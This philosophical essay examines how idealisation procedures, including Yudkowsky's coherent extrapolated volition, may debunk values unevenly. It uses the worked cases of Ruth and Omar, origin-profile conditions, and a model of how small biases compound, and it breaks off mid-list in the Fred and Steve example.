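# Selective debunking of disfavoured values when a person's morality is idealised

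## What is an idealisation procedure, and what does debunking do in it?

An idealisation procedure turns a person's present values into the values they would hold if they were better informed and had reflected more. Philosophers have used such procedures to define what is good for someone. Some AI researchers have proposed one as the goal for a very powerful machine, so that it would serve what people would want on reflection rather than what they happen to ask for. The builder is whoever designs or runs the procedure, and the subject is the person whose values go into it.

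A procedure of this kind usually does more than add facts. It also discards some values because of where they came from, for example evolution, emotion or upbringing. An argument that a value or moral belief deserves less trust because of what caused it is a debunking argument. Nearly every value has some such cause in its past, so the builder has to choose which histories to hold against which values. A builder who does this more readily to values they reject than to others with the same kind of origin is engaged in selective debunking. (Many philosophers use "selective" more loosely, for any debunking that takes aim at some moral beliefs and not all. "Targeted" is a better word for that, and it is not in itself a fault.)

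### Why idealise values at all?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) explains the motive for idealisation with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but it is in B, and the person he asks knows this. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper could advise Fred, open the boxes for him, hand over B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him learn a lesson about guessing, but it would not be help to hand over A and see no problem.

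Yudkowsky describes in four ways what is wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be happier with B. He would regret choosing A but would not regret choosing B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and wanted A only because he guessed it held the diamond. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All four descriptions favour B, which is why the case feels so easy. With moral values, they can give different answers. Suppose someone gives up the family religion after years of argument, feels happier and never regrets it. By those measures, the change was good. But people can also be happy with a change that a skilled talker persuaded them to make. And unlike the choice of box, the religion was never a guess about where to find something else the person wanted, so there is no box to open that would show which side was right. Whoever idealises moral values therefore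 needs another way to tell a mistaken value from a sound one, and the value's origin is an obvious place to look.

Yudkowsky also measures how far a procedure has moved from the person it started with, which he calls distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would allow only short distances when humans do this for one another, because people are bad at this sort of prediction and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. Under that limit, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a machine, and his own proposal goes well beyond short distance.

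### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal was that a powerful AI should carry out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what an improved version of that person would want. Yudkowsky describes the improvements, in what he calls poetic terms, with four clauses:

- "Knew more": the subject has the relevant facts. This is Fred and the diamond.
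- "Thought faster": the subject has had more time and more brainpower. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, and after another week of thought would see and prefer a much simpler way. Yudkowsky includes thinking smarter under this clause.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": everyone has traits they would change if they could. The procedure takes account of the subject's wish to be a better person, so a desire can drop out because the subject would disown it (Yudkowsky's own cases concern hatred).
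- "Had grown up farther together": people develop in company. The procedure has to model how they would influence one another, including the social forces that make them nicer, and should not predict the person each would become alone in a padded cell.

The procedure has four more conditions. Where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, it should act on those that cohere. Coherence is not decided by majority vote, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one among 60%. The extrapolation must proceed "as we wish that extrapolated", counting only the desires that the subject would want counted. The last condition, about interpretation, lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

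None of the clauses mentions debunking. It comes in most naturally through knowing more, since a subject might learn where their own values came from, and through the wish to be a better person. A later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes self-knowledge a separate direction of improvement, alongside knowing more about the world and hearing more arguments. It also adds some self-control, and concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person get to control the others.

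Philosophers took the origins of desires into account in idealisation well before this. Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean whatever it is rational to desire, and *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes his test. The subject goes through "cognitive psychotherapy", repeatedly and vividly calling to mind all the available information that could affect a desire. A thing is good if the subject would still desire it afterwards. Most of the desires Brandt lists as mistaken have bad origins. The list includes desires that rest on false beliefs, desires picked up from advertising or cultural prejudice, aversions generalised from one untypical case (a single dog bite, say), and cravings left by severe deprivation in childhood.

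### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: some process explains why the person holds the belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth of the matter.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The clearest example of a belief that can be debunked is one that a person settled on by flipping a coin. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland 2019) gives another example, in which you discover that you hold a belief only because someone hypnotised you into it a few weeks ago. Once you know that, you lose your justification for the belief, however convincing it still feels.

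The causal premise is hard to establish because almost any full causal story of a belief includes something irrelevant to the truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, which does not discredit relativity. An irrelevant cause debunks a belief only if nothing that tracks the truth also helps explain why the person holds it. Kahane also discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx may have later found good reasons for them, and if those reasons kept him convinced, the disease does not debunk his belief.

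Philosophers also disagree over how to state the epistemic premise. Kahane's version, as Cosker-Rowland reads it, is that a belief loses its justification if the person would have held it even had it been false. That seems too strict. A jury that convicts on eyewitness, fingerprint and DNA evidence would also have convicted an innocent defendant if conspirators had planted all of it, but nobody thinks this bare possibility undermines an ordinary verdict. Cosker-Rowland therefore requires good reason to think that the distorting cause really operated, and that it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. I think this is the better rule for a builder to follow, because it rules out discarding a value based only on a story about how it might have arisen.

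Debunking a moral belief gives a reason to give it up, but does not show that it is false, still less that the opposite belief is true. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, and then learns that its author made everything up. The reader should stop believing the book, though the events might by luck have happened. Debunking has the most force when people have run out of further reasons and can only report how things strike them. Kahane points out that moral disputes often reach this stage.

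Anyone who debunks some moral beliefs and keeps others must also explain why the debunking argument does not apply to the ones they keep. If you learned that a hypnotist had implanted two beliefs in you on the same afternoon, and you dropped only one, you would have to explain why the hypnosis did not count against the other. Cosker-Rowland calls this part of the argument the "vindicatory claim". A shorter name is an exemption, a claim that a criterion does not apply to some value, so the value stays. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people think they have stronger reason to help their own children than to help strangers. They exempt the conviction, reached by careful reflection, that everyone's good matters equally, because they say evolution does not similarly explain it.

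### If values are not true or false

Debunking assumes that there is a truth about values for a process to track or miss. Kahane stresses that many debunkers overlook this assumption. If a person's deepest concerns are the source of value, there is no independent truth that those concerns could fail to match, so the epistemic premise does not apply.

On that view, a value can still be debunked in the sense that the subject would drop it on learning its origin. Prinz and Rossi, in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, trace a version of this idea through the philosophers Raymond Geuss and Bernard Williams, who were concerned with people's acceptance of political power. The test is whether people would keep a belief once they realised how they had come to hold it. Williams saw a difficulty in running this test, because almost any belief passes if it is measured against people's current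 beliefs, and the test achieves nothing distinctive if the standard is wholly external. He therefore wanted to start from what people now believe and imagine them going through a process of criticism. In an idealisation procedure, the builder has to design that process.

A further problem with relying on what the subject would drop is that someone who drops a value on hearing an ugly story about its origins may have seen a reason to, or may just have been shaken. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, describes "genealogical anxiety", the worry that a belief or value will lose its standing once its accidental origins are known. Nietzsche's bloody and discreditable history of modern morality raises a similar question. Srinivasan notes that scholars still dispute whether he was offering readers a reason to abandon that morality or only loosening its hold on them.

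### Ruth and Omar

Ruth believes she owes far more to her brother and cousins than to strangers, and that she also has duties to the dead. She promised her mother she would look after the family grave, and twice a year she drives four hours to do it, although nobody living would mind if she stopped. Omar believes a stranger's suffering matters exactly as much as his brother's, so he gives away a third of his salary. The same builder is to idealise both of them, and agrees with Omar.

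The builder uses three debunking criteria, which are features of a value's origin that count as reasons to discard it. A value meets one if it evolved because it aided reproduction, if strong emotion drives it, or if the person absorbed it in childhood.

Evolution may count against Omar's values as well as Ruth's. It seems to count against Ruth's because parents who favour their own children tend to have more children who survive, whereas de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite a number of biologists for the view that natural selection would not produce concern for strangers for their own sake. Kahane replies that impartial concern may be family concern extended by reasoning. He imagines a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. A critic tells the man that his backyard isn't special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all of it. The critic is right about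 the backyard, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Omar's concern to relieve pain also depends on the belief that pain is bad, which has as obvious an evolutionary explanation as any. His best defence is that he reached his view by direct reflection and not by extending what he felt for his family, but the builder would have to check this against his history. The builder must also assess Ruth's values separately, because her duties to the dead are harder to explain by reproduction than her duties to her brother.

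Emotion also influences the values on both sides. Ruth loves her family and still grieves for her mother. Omar cannot look at a photograph of a starving child without distress, and Kahane shows how an egoist could use that against him by asking why he should sacrifice his own welfare because an accident of evolution made him sensitive to other people's suffering. The builder might answer that Omar acts on a calm principle. But Ruth might say the same about keeping a promise, and after twenty years of driving to the cemetery she may feel less than he does. It is also not obvious that emotion should count against a value. In Yudkowsky's account of coherence, a wish gains weight when people back it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy.

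Kahane quotes a question that the philosopher Roger Crisp would have people ask about their own moral intuitions: "Is [the intuition] a product of my upbringing?" Ruth learned to honour the dead from a mother who took her to the cemetery. Suppose that Omar's parents sent him every week to a church that taught him to treat every stranger as a neighbour. The criterion then applies equally to his value and to hers. A secular upbringing would not clearly exempt him either, since Cosker-Rowland reports an argument by Folke Tersman that impartial moral views may themselves be a legacy of Christian ethics.

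The builder could apply all three criteria to everything they cover, but Kahane doubts that much recognisable morality would survive even a thorough purge of evolutionary influence. The purge might remove the value of pleasure, health and staying alive, along with Ruth's duties and Omar's. A builder who wants to keep Omar's concern for strangers must therefore exempt it, and consider whether the same exemption would cover Ruth's duties.

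## When does treating two values differently count as selective debunking?

A builder who discards Ruth's duties to the dead but keeps Omar's concern for strangers may be acting fairly, because the two values may have different histories. It is selective debunking if the histories match in every respect the builder considers relevant, and the builder treats the values differently because of disapproval of one of them.

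### The condition

Write P(a) for the origin profile of a value a, meaning how it scores on every debunking criterion in use. Write v(a) for the verdict on it, keep or discard. The builder applies the criteria evenly when this holds for every pair of values a and b:

If P(a) = P(b), then v(a) = v(b), whatever a and b are about and whoever holds them.

The verdict depends only on the profile. A clerk who has never heard of Ruth or Omar could work out every verdict from the scores alone. If the clerk has to ask what a value is, or whose it is, the builder is not applying the criteria evenly.

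The condition is weak because 256 different rules satisfy it. Three yes-or-no criteria give eight possible profiles, and the builder can choose to keep or discard the values with each profile. One rule keeps every value, another discards every value, and a perverse one discards only the values that meet none of the criteria.

The condition also applies only when two values match exactly. If the builder scores each criterion from 0 to 100, hardly any two values will match, so the builder can satisfy the condition while favouring anyone they like. We can fix this by adding that a builder who discards a must also discard b if b does at least as badly as a on every criterion. This addition also excludes the perverse rule, but it assumes that meeting a criterion never counts in a value's favour.

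The profile must include any factor used to exempt a value from debunking. Suppose the builder says that upbringing does not count against Omar's concern for strangers, because he examined that concern as an adult and kept it. Adult examination now affects the verdict, so the builder has to add it to the profile and score Ruth's values on it too.

A builder can treat values inconsistently without debunking selectively. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, the philosophers Kumar and May (2019) discuss a study by Shai Danziger and colleagues in which judges granted parole to roughly 65% of applicants after a meal and to almost none just before one. Kumar and May warn against relying on a single study, but if the finding is right, the judges treated like cases differently without disadvantaging any particular kind of prisoner. A tired or careless builder might be inconsistent in the same way. Debunking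 is selective when the inconsistency disadvantages the values the builder rejects, whether or not the builder notices.

### Ruth and Omar

Suppose the builder scores four values on the three criteria as follows. Each score is disputable, but the builder has to choose some scores.

| Value | Evolved because it aided reproduction | Strong emotion drives it | The person absorbed it in childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
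| Ruth: she has duties to the dead | No | No | Yes |
| Ruth: it is wrong to hurt animals | No | No | Yes |
| Ruth: she owes more to her brother than to strangers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar: a stranger's suffering matters as much as his brother's | No | Yes | Yes |

The mother who took Ruth to the cemetery also taught her, in the same years, not to hurt animals. Ruth got both values from her upbringing, so if that is enough reason to discard one, it is enough to discard both. The builder could also decide that upbringing alone is not enough, and keep both. But a builder who agrees with Ruth about animals might dismiss only the lesson about the grave as mere upbringing, and say that the lesson about animals helped her see something real. That would be selective debunking.

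Ruth's duty to her brother, by contrast, meets all three criteria, so the builder may discard it and keep her other two values. Ruth might object that the criteria are bad, but she could not complain that the builder applied them unevenly.

Like her duties to the dead, Omar's concern for strangers meets the childhood criterion. It also meets the emotion criterion, because photographs of starving children move him. So the builder can't discard her duties and keep his concern. The builder might change Omar's emotion score to "No" on the ground that he acts on a calm principle, but the two profiles would then be equal, and the verdicts would still have to match.

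To keep only Omar's value, the builder needs some further difference in origin. Perhaps Omar spent a year in his twenties reading the best arguments against his view and still believed it afterwards. The builder could reasonably decide that this makes up for a childhood origin, but then has to find out whether Ruth has done anything similar. She may have asked herself, during her many hours in the car, whether anyone can owe the dead anything. The builder has a basis for treating the two values differently only after finding out that she didn't.

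The words "whoever holds them" allow this comparison between two people. Some would not accept those words because they would rather judge each subject by that subject's own standards.

### What selective debunking is not

A debunking argument can target one kind of moral belief and still be even-handed. In *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, the philosopher Kelly targets moral judgements influenced by disgust. (The "selective" in his title means targeted.) He starts from the general premise that if a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the judgements it influences, we should discount its contribution to them. He points out that this premise doesn't refer to any moral theory.

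He then argues that disgust is such a mechanism. It combines a defence against poisonous food with a defence against infection, and both tend to produce false alarms. Disgust later evolved to support social norms and group boundaries too, but it kept features of those earlier defences. Fear of contamination helps people avoid disease, but in social life it produces irrational worries about moral taint. Kelly's case depends on the details of this evolutionary explanation, and he does not think that every such explanation debunks. He also allows that a judgement accompanied by disgust may be justified if something other than the disgust justifies it.

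A builder could use this argument selectively. Kelly's examples of issues that provoke disgust include same-sex marriage, human cloning and pornography, and a builder with liberal views might find it easy to discount a subject's disgust at any of them. But people also feel disgust at cheating and hypocrisy, as Kumar and May mention. To use the argument evenly, a builder who discounts one subject's disgust at cloning must also discount another's disgust at a hypocritical politician. If the builder looks for independent reasons to condemn hypocrisy, they must look just as hard for such reasons to object to cloning.

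A builder can also apply the same test to everyone and still remove more of one person's values than another's. Suppose Ruth took eight of her ten main values from her parents and never thought about them again, while Omar took two of his ten that way. A builder who discards unexamined childhood values will remove eight of hers and two of his, but the difference comes from how they formed their values. By the same reasoning, equal removal rates would not show that the builder had applied the test evenly.

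Finally, a builder may openly exclude a value because of its content. For example, the builder might refuse to keep any wish to see other people suffer, wherever the wish came from. This is not debunking, because it relies on no claim about the value's origin, and v in the notation above is only the verdict on that origin. The builder can debunk evenly and then, as a separate step, remove any value on a published list.

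Even if the two steps remove the same values, it matters to the subject which one the builder uses, because it affects what she can argue about. If the builder says that duties to the dead are foolish and that no procedure should preserve them, Ruth can argue that they are not foolish. If the builder instead says that her sense of duty is a product of her upbringing, she has to argue about her childhood, even though that was never the builder's real objection. Whether a builder is ever entitled to exclude values because of their content is a separate question.

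### Some hard pairs

Kumar and May list reciprocity and retribution among the moral concerns that evolution plausibly shaped. Gratitude moves people to repay favours, much as the desire for revenge moves them to repay injuries. Strong emotion drives both, and many people learn both at home. The two match on all three criteria, so a builder who discards revenge on those grounds must also discard gratitude.

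Revenge hurts people, which is a good reason to object to it, but that reason concerns the effects of revenge rather than its origin. A builder who relies on that reason is excluding revenge for its content and should admit this.

A better reply is that anger distorts people's judgement and gratitude does not. This at least concerns the process, but the builder would need evidence for it. Kumar and May give the example of a parent who punishes a child whenever the child makes the parent angry. The child learns something about morality if the parent gets angry at lying, stealing and hitting, even though the method seems hopeless taken alone. A vengeful person's anger may respond to real wrongs in the same way. Gratitude can also mislead people, as when a customer accepts a free gift from a salesman and then feels obliged to buy something. The builder has to compare how often anger and gratitude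 mislead people, and should not compare revenge at its worst with gratitude at its best.

It is easier to find a real difference between love of one's children and distrust of outsiders. Duties to kin and loyalty to the group are both on Kumar and May's list, so the evolution criterion covers both. But distrust often depends on false beliefs. A man who distrusts newcomers because of a false rumour about crime has no reason to distrust them once he learns the truth. A father may be wrong about his son's talent for the piano, but his love does not depend on that talent. If the builder adds "depends on a false belief about the facts" to the criteria, the two values get different scores for a good reason.

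The man's neighbour distrusts the same newcomers because two of them robbed him. His belief about the robbery is true, although he may have generalised too quickly from it. The builder has to score his distrust separately and cannot discard it just because most distrust of outsiders comes from rumours. Two people who hold the same value can therefore have different origin profiles for it.

The builder's choice of description can also decide the verdict. Kumar and May give the example of someone who accepts affirmative action for black people but not for white people. The difference between the two cases looks arbitrary if we describe it as skin colour, but may look relevant if we describe it as past mistreatment or exposure to discrimination. Similarly, "favouring people like oneself" describes both the father and the man who distrusts newcomers, while "caring for someone who depends on one"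 describes only the father. Kumar and May advise describing the factor properly and from the individual's own perspective. To do that, a builder would have to find out what these two men are responding to.

The last pair shows a problem with the definition. A woman's parents taught her that adults should take their aged parents into their homes. Her cousin learned from lecturers and friends at university that adults owe their parents nothing special. The childhood criterion counts against the woman's value but not her cousin's. Because the profiles differ, the builder can discard hers, keep his and still satisfy the condition.

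This looks like what the condition was meant to prevent, and the fault is in the criterion. The reason to distrust values from childhood is presumably that children accept what they hear from people they depend on, before they can judge it. But students can also adopt a view from people whose approval they want, without hearing the case against it. If that is the real worry, the builder should make it the criterion and ask both cousins how they came to their views. He may have argued with his lecturers for months before he agreed with them, or she may have done the same with her parents. The condition takes the criteria as given, so the builder has to check separately whether each criterion covers every case its rationale applies to.

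### Mannheim and Bloor

The idea that people should examine their own side in the same way as the other is much older than any proposal to idealise values. The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued for it in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), and Max Horkheimer's critical essay on the book, *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930), sets out his argument. Marxists had explained the ideas of the bourgeoisie by its place in society. Mannheim thought they had not gone far enough, because they looked for socially conditioned thought only among their opponents. He called this the "special" version of the theory. In the "general" version, analysts treat every group's ideas this way, including their own, so not even Marxism can claim unrestricted validity.

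Mannheim thought the special version could not last. Napoleon had used "ideologue" as a term of contempt for philosophers who opposed him, and Marxists later turned the charge against the ruling class. Nothing then prevented their opponents from using the same method on them.

Mannheim asked people to investigate their own ideas, but a person can do that without applying debunking evenly. Suppose the builder honestly examines why they agree with Omar and finds that almost everyone they met at university agreed with him too. They write this down but keep Omar's value, while discarding Ruth's because of the people she grew up with. The builder has examined their own ideas but has not given the same verdict to values with the same kind of origin.

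David Bloor made a similar demand of people who study science. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* summarises the four rules in his *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should explain both true and false beliefs, and both rational and irrational ones. Their explanations should be symmetrical, so that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". And they should be able to apply their explanations to sociology itself.

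Bloor's third rule, the symmetry principle, excludes the common kind of history in which people believed in astronomy because of the evidence and in astrology because they were credulous. Under it, the historian should consider the same kinds of cause for both beliefs, though the actual causes may differ. A builder can break this rule before reaching any verdict, by explaining Ruth's values through her mother and Omar's through his reasoning. Omar also had parents and Ruth can also reason, so the builder has to look for both kinds of cause in both people.

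After that, the builder's task differs from Bloor's, because a sociologist can leave open whether a belief is true, but a builder has to keep or discard each value. If the builder looks equally hard at both people and finds that Omar reasoned his way to his view while Ruth never thought about hers, the builder can reach different verdicts and still be applying the same standard to both.

One might object that beliefs with the same origin often deserve different treatment. A pupil may learn from the same teacher that seven eights are fifty-six and that the country's old generals were all heroes. It would be absurd to insist that the pupil keep both beliefs or drop both. But the pupil can check the multiplication by counting, and from then on the teacher is no longer the main reason for believing it. The profile should record such independent support for every value that has it. However, people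 seldom agree on what would count as checking a moral value.

### Broad criteria and the debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May argue that debunking arguments based on criteria as broad as evolution, emotion and upbringing fail for a systematic reason, which they call the debunker's dilemma. The debunker has to find a process that is both defective and the main basis of the beliefs. The processes that research has so far clearly shown to be defective have little influence on large classes of belief, and it is not clear that the highly influential processes are defective.

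Framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by the wording or order of the questions, are clearly defective. But Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton in which roughly 80% of people's moral intuitions stayed the same, and that figure leaves out the studies that found no effect. They make a similar point about incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the act being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room. It might move an average rating from 5 to 15 on a hundred-point scale of wrongness, which leaves the act looking more or less innocent. Another meta-analysis, by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, found no significant effect after correcting for overestimates in the published literature.

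Evolution has much more influence, but Kumar and May deny that this discredits the beliefs it has shaped. Evolution gave people concerns about fairness, suffering and loyalty, and people judge what is right by these concerns rather than by what will leave them the most descendants. Such concerns look like reasonable guides to morality.

A debunker could reply that this assumes something about what morality is like. Kumar and May accept that it does, but say that the debunker must make such an assumption too, because nobody can claim that a process misses the truth without some idea of what the truth is. This makes it hard for a builder to stay neutral. A builder who thinks that morality is fundamentally impartial will see family feeling as a distortion, while one who thinks that loyalty is a central part of morality will see it as a fairly good guide. The two could agree on every fact about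 how Ruth's values evolved and still disagree about whether to discard those values.

Kumar and May take another example from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that automatic emotional reactions make people refuse to push a man off a footbridge, even to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five others. One trigger for the reaction is the use of muscular force on the victim. Kumar and May agree that muscular force seems morally irrelevant, but they say it has a substantial effect only in combination with other features, such as an intention to harm. Together these features amount to something like deliberate assault, which is much less obviously irrelevant.

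Kumar and May think the dilemma arises because a large class of moral beliefs has many causes, and because the same cause can mislead people about one subject and help them with another. Kelly's argument also depends on this second point, since he thinks disgust is a better guide to infection than to morals. The point is compatible with even application, though it may seem not to be, since even application gives the same verdict whatever a value is about. A criterion can name the subject on which a process goes wrong, as long as it does not name the answer. "Disgust about sexual conduct" would count equally against someone who finds homosexuality disgusting and someone who finds celibacy disgusting. A criterion can also mention how a belief relates to the person's situation. "Benefits the person who holds it" applies to a landlord who thinks rents should rise and to a tenant who thinks they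 should fall.

A builder who uses broad criteria for debunking will need many exemptions, because evolution and upbringing have influenced nearly everything people value. Each exemption gives the builder another chance to favour the values they like. Kahane thought that evolutionary debunking, if it works at all, must overturn a great deal of morality, so nobody can use it piecemeal. Kumar and May think that sweeping arguments fail but narrow ones can succeed.

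The narrow arguments they recommend rely on consistency. Each argument concerns two moral beliefs about similar cases, and draws on experiments to explain why a person judges the cases differently. If the difference that explains this is morally irrelevant, the person is not justified in holding both beliefs. In their example, Frank thinks that dog fighting is wrong and factory farming is acceptable. He then discovers that he judges them differently only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not, so he ought to treat the two alike.

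Frank can't work out from consistency alone which belief to change. Kumar and May note that popular commentators on the parole study often conclude that hungry judges are too harsh. The results are equally consistent with well-fed judges being too lenient. Kumar and May settle such cases by looking at which belief has more independent support. If Frank has better reason to think dog fighting wrong than to think factory farming acceptable, he should give up his belief about farming.

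A builder can apply the same reasoning to their own verdicts. Suppose they have discarded Ruth's duties to the dead and kept Omar's concern for strangers, and the only difference they can find is that they agree with Omar. Then at least one of the verdicts is unjustified, but the builder may have been either too harsh on Ruth or too lenient on Omar. Frank could settle the matter by weighing his own beliefs, because he was correcting only himself. If the builder does the same, whether Ruth keeps her value depends on the builder's confidence in their own beliefs, even though she may be just as sure of her value.

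## Where can selective debunking hide in a procedure that looks neutral?

The rule of even application compares origin profiles, but someone has to fill them in. Suppose the builder questions Ruth for a week and finds that she absorbed her duties to the dead in childhood, then asks Omar a few friendly questions and records no childhood influence. The recorded profiles now differ, so the builder can discard her value and keep his without breaking the rule. Someone who checks the verdicts against the scores will find no mistake, because the builder favoured Omar earlier, by questioning him less thoroughly.

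### The builder's choices in order

Nobody can trace the history of everything a person values, so the builder begins with a list of values to examine. Ruth's four-hour drive to a cemetery looks odd enough to invite questions. A builder who agrees with Omar may find the belief that everyone's suffering matters equally too obvious to need explaining, and may never list it. The builder also decides how to divide up what people value. If the builder lists "visits the grave", "keeps promises to the dead" and "honours her ancestors" for Ruth, but only "cares about suffering" for Omar, she has three values at risk and he has one.

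The builder then adopts the debunking criteria. There are respectable reasons to include evolution. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that on a wide range of approaches, nobody can solve the problem of aligning AI without carefully addressing evolutionary debunking arguments. But the builder still has to word the criterion, and "evolved because it aided reproduction" covers less than "evolution influenced it". "Absorbed in childhood" needs an age limit. If Omar's parents first took him to church when he was thirteen, a limit of eighteen catches his concern for strangers and a limit of twelve lets it through. (A builder might also choose criteria for the values they would hit, which is a problem even if everyone then applies them evenly.)

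Selective debunking can also hide in how long a builder searches for a suspect origin. Most people have had a persuasive parent or an admired teacher, and a longer search is more likely to find one. If each interview has an independent 20% chance of producing something that looks suspect, five interviews have a 67% chance of producing at least one such finding. A builder might use the same criteria and questions for Ruth and Omar, but keep interviewing Ruth's relatives until one of them mentions her mother's influence and stop after a single clean interview with Omar's sister.

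The builder must also decide how much evidence is enough. When Ruth's brother says, "Mum drilled it into her," the builder marks the childhood criterion as met. When Omar's sister says something similar about the church, the builder asks whether Omar was listening and whether he would have reached the same view anyway. These are good questions, and Cosker-Rowland's standard for debunking requires something like them, but the builder should have asked them about Ruth too.

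Other influences may offset even a proven distortion. Perhaps Ruth's friends have teased her about the grave for twenty years, and she still goes. Their pressure works against her upbringing, which gives some reason to think that her mother's influence is no longer all that sustains the value. The builder will find such influences only by looking for them. A builder who thinks of reflection as reading books and arguing in seminars will find plenty of reflection in Omar's life and may miss what Ruth worked out in the car.

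Exemptions also leave room for selective debunking. Omar says he reached his view by careful thought, and the builder accepts this. Ruth says the same, but the builder asks how she can be sure she wasn't rationalising. Almost nobody can be sure of that, so the builder can refuse any exemption by demanding certainty.

Finally, the builder looks at the results and decides whether to stop. If the procedure has kept Ruth's duties to the dead, the builder may suspect a fault and go back over the interviews. If it has discarded them, the result looks right and the builder moves on. But real procedures contain faults. Suppose five faults wrongly saved values the builder rejects and another five wrongly saved values the builder likes. A builder who investigates only surprising results will find the first five and miss the others. Each correction is justified, but the remaining faults all favour values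 the builder likes, so the procedure is less even-handed than before.

### When the evidence for an origin is thin

These choices matter more when the facts about a value's origins are unclear, as they often are for evolutionary origins. In *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, Isserow (2019) examines two accounts of moral evolution that philosophers have used for debunking and finds both weakly supported.

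Richard Joyce argues that people evolved the capacity for moral judgement because they cooperate more reliably when they believe they must. Isserow replies that emotions such as guilt could already have made cooperation reliable, as Robert Frank's work suggests. Joyce also thinks that morality requires language. But language depends on considerable cooperation, so people with language probably had strong motives to cooperate before they had morality. Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped basic tendencies to favour some things over others, which then shaped people's considered judgements. Isserow objects that moral judgements vary greatly between cultures, and that Street leaves out most of the steps between an ape's tendencies and a person's judgements.

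Isserow contrasts them with Francisco Ayala's account, in which morality is a by-product of general intelligence. The abilities to foresee consequences, compare outcomes and choose between actions let people make tools and also think about right and wrong. This origin does not obviously discredit morality. Ayala's account also has weaknesses, such as its neglect of the empathy found in other apes. Isserow concludes that the evidence cannot decide between the accounts, and that neither side may simply adopt the one that suits its philosophy.

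A builder is in a harder position, because these accounts concern the moral faculties as a whole and the builder needs the origin of a particular value. The builder could easily trace Ruth's loyalty to her brother to ancient tendencies, following Street's account, and Omar's impartiality to the power to reason, following Ayala's. Both accounts have serious defenders, but the decision to apply one to Ruth and the other to Omar would not come from the evidence.

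The builder might admit that nobody knows where a value came from, but Isserow suggests that this ignorance may itself be a problem. She imagines Leia, who has taken either a placebo or a drug that makes people's beliefs about colour unreliable. Leia sees a yellow square but does not know which pill she took. Isserow argues that Leia does not know the square is yellow, even if she took the placebo. In the same way, people who must suspend judgement about whether their moral beliefs have a reliable origin may lack moral knowledge. Isserow considers this a serious worry but does not claim to have settled it.

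A builder can defend either keeping a value until someone shows that its origin is bad or discarding it until someone shows that its origin is good. The second default would remove many values, but a builder who always used it would at least treat them evenly. Switching between the two defaults is enough to make debunking selective. For example, the builder might reject Ruth's value because "we cannot rule out that this is mere upbringing" and keep Omar's because "nobody has shown that this is mere upbringing", even though both statements may be true of both values.

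### How small gaps multiply

A builder might favour some values slightly at every stage. Suppose the builder rejects 1,000 values and favours another 1,000 with the same origins. The builder examines a rejected value with probability 0.9, finds a suspect origin for an examined one with probability 0.8, and then denies it an exemption with probability 0.9. For favoured values, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7.

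| Values remaining in line for removal | Rejected by the builder | Favoured by the builder |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the builder chooses which to examine | 900 | 700 |
| After the search for a suspect origin | 720 | 420 |
| After exemptions (the builder removes these) | 648 | 294 |

The builder removes a rejected value with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 and a favoured one with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294. The probabilities differ by only 0.2 at each step, but the final gap is 0.354, and rejected values are removed 2.2 times as often as favoured ones.

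This would be hard to notice by looking at any one stage. With 20 values of each kind, the builder would examine about 18 of the rejected ones and 14 of the favoured ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who audits the exemptions sees only the values that reached that stage, and so misses the 580 favoured values that the builder never examined, or examined and cleared.

Correcting one stage also helps less than one might expect. If a strict new rule makes the builder deny exemptions to favoured values with probability 0.9 as well, the chance that favoured values are removed rises only to 0.378, and about three quarters of the gap between them and disfavoured values remains.

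The probabilities are invented, and psychologists would have to test whether people show gaps like these. The arithmetic also assumes that the gaps all favour the same person. A merely careless builder would be too hard on Ruth at one stage and on Omar at another, so some of the errors would cancel out.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky gives an example of an idealisation that discards a wish because of its origin. Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve, and says that he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. Yudkowsky imagines examining Fred's mind directly and finding four things:

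- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This wish would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth.
- He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk of protecting others is rationalisation.
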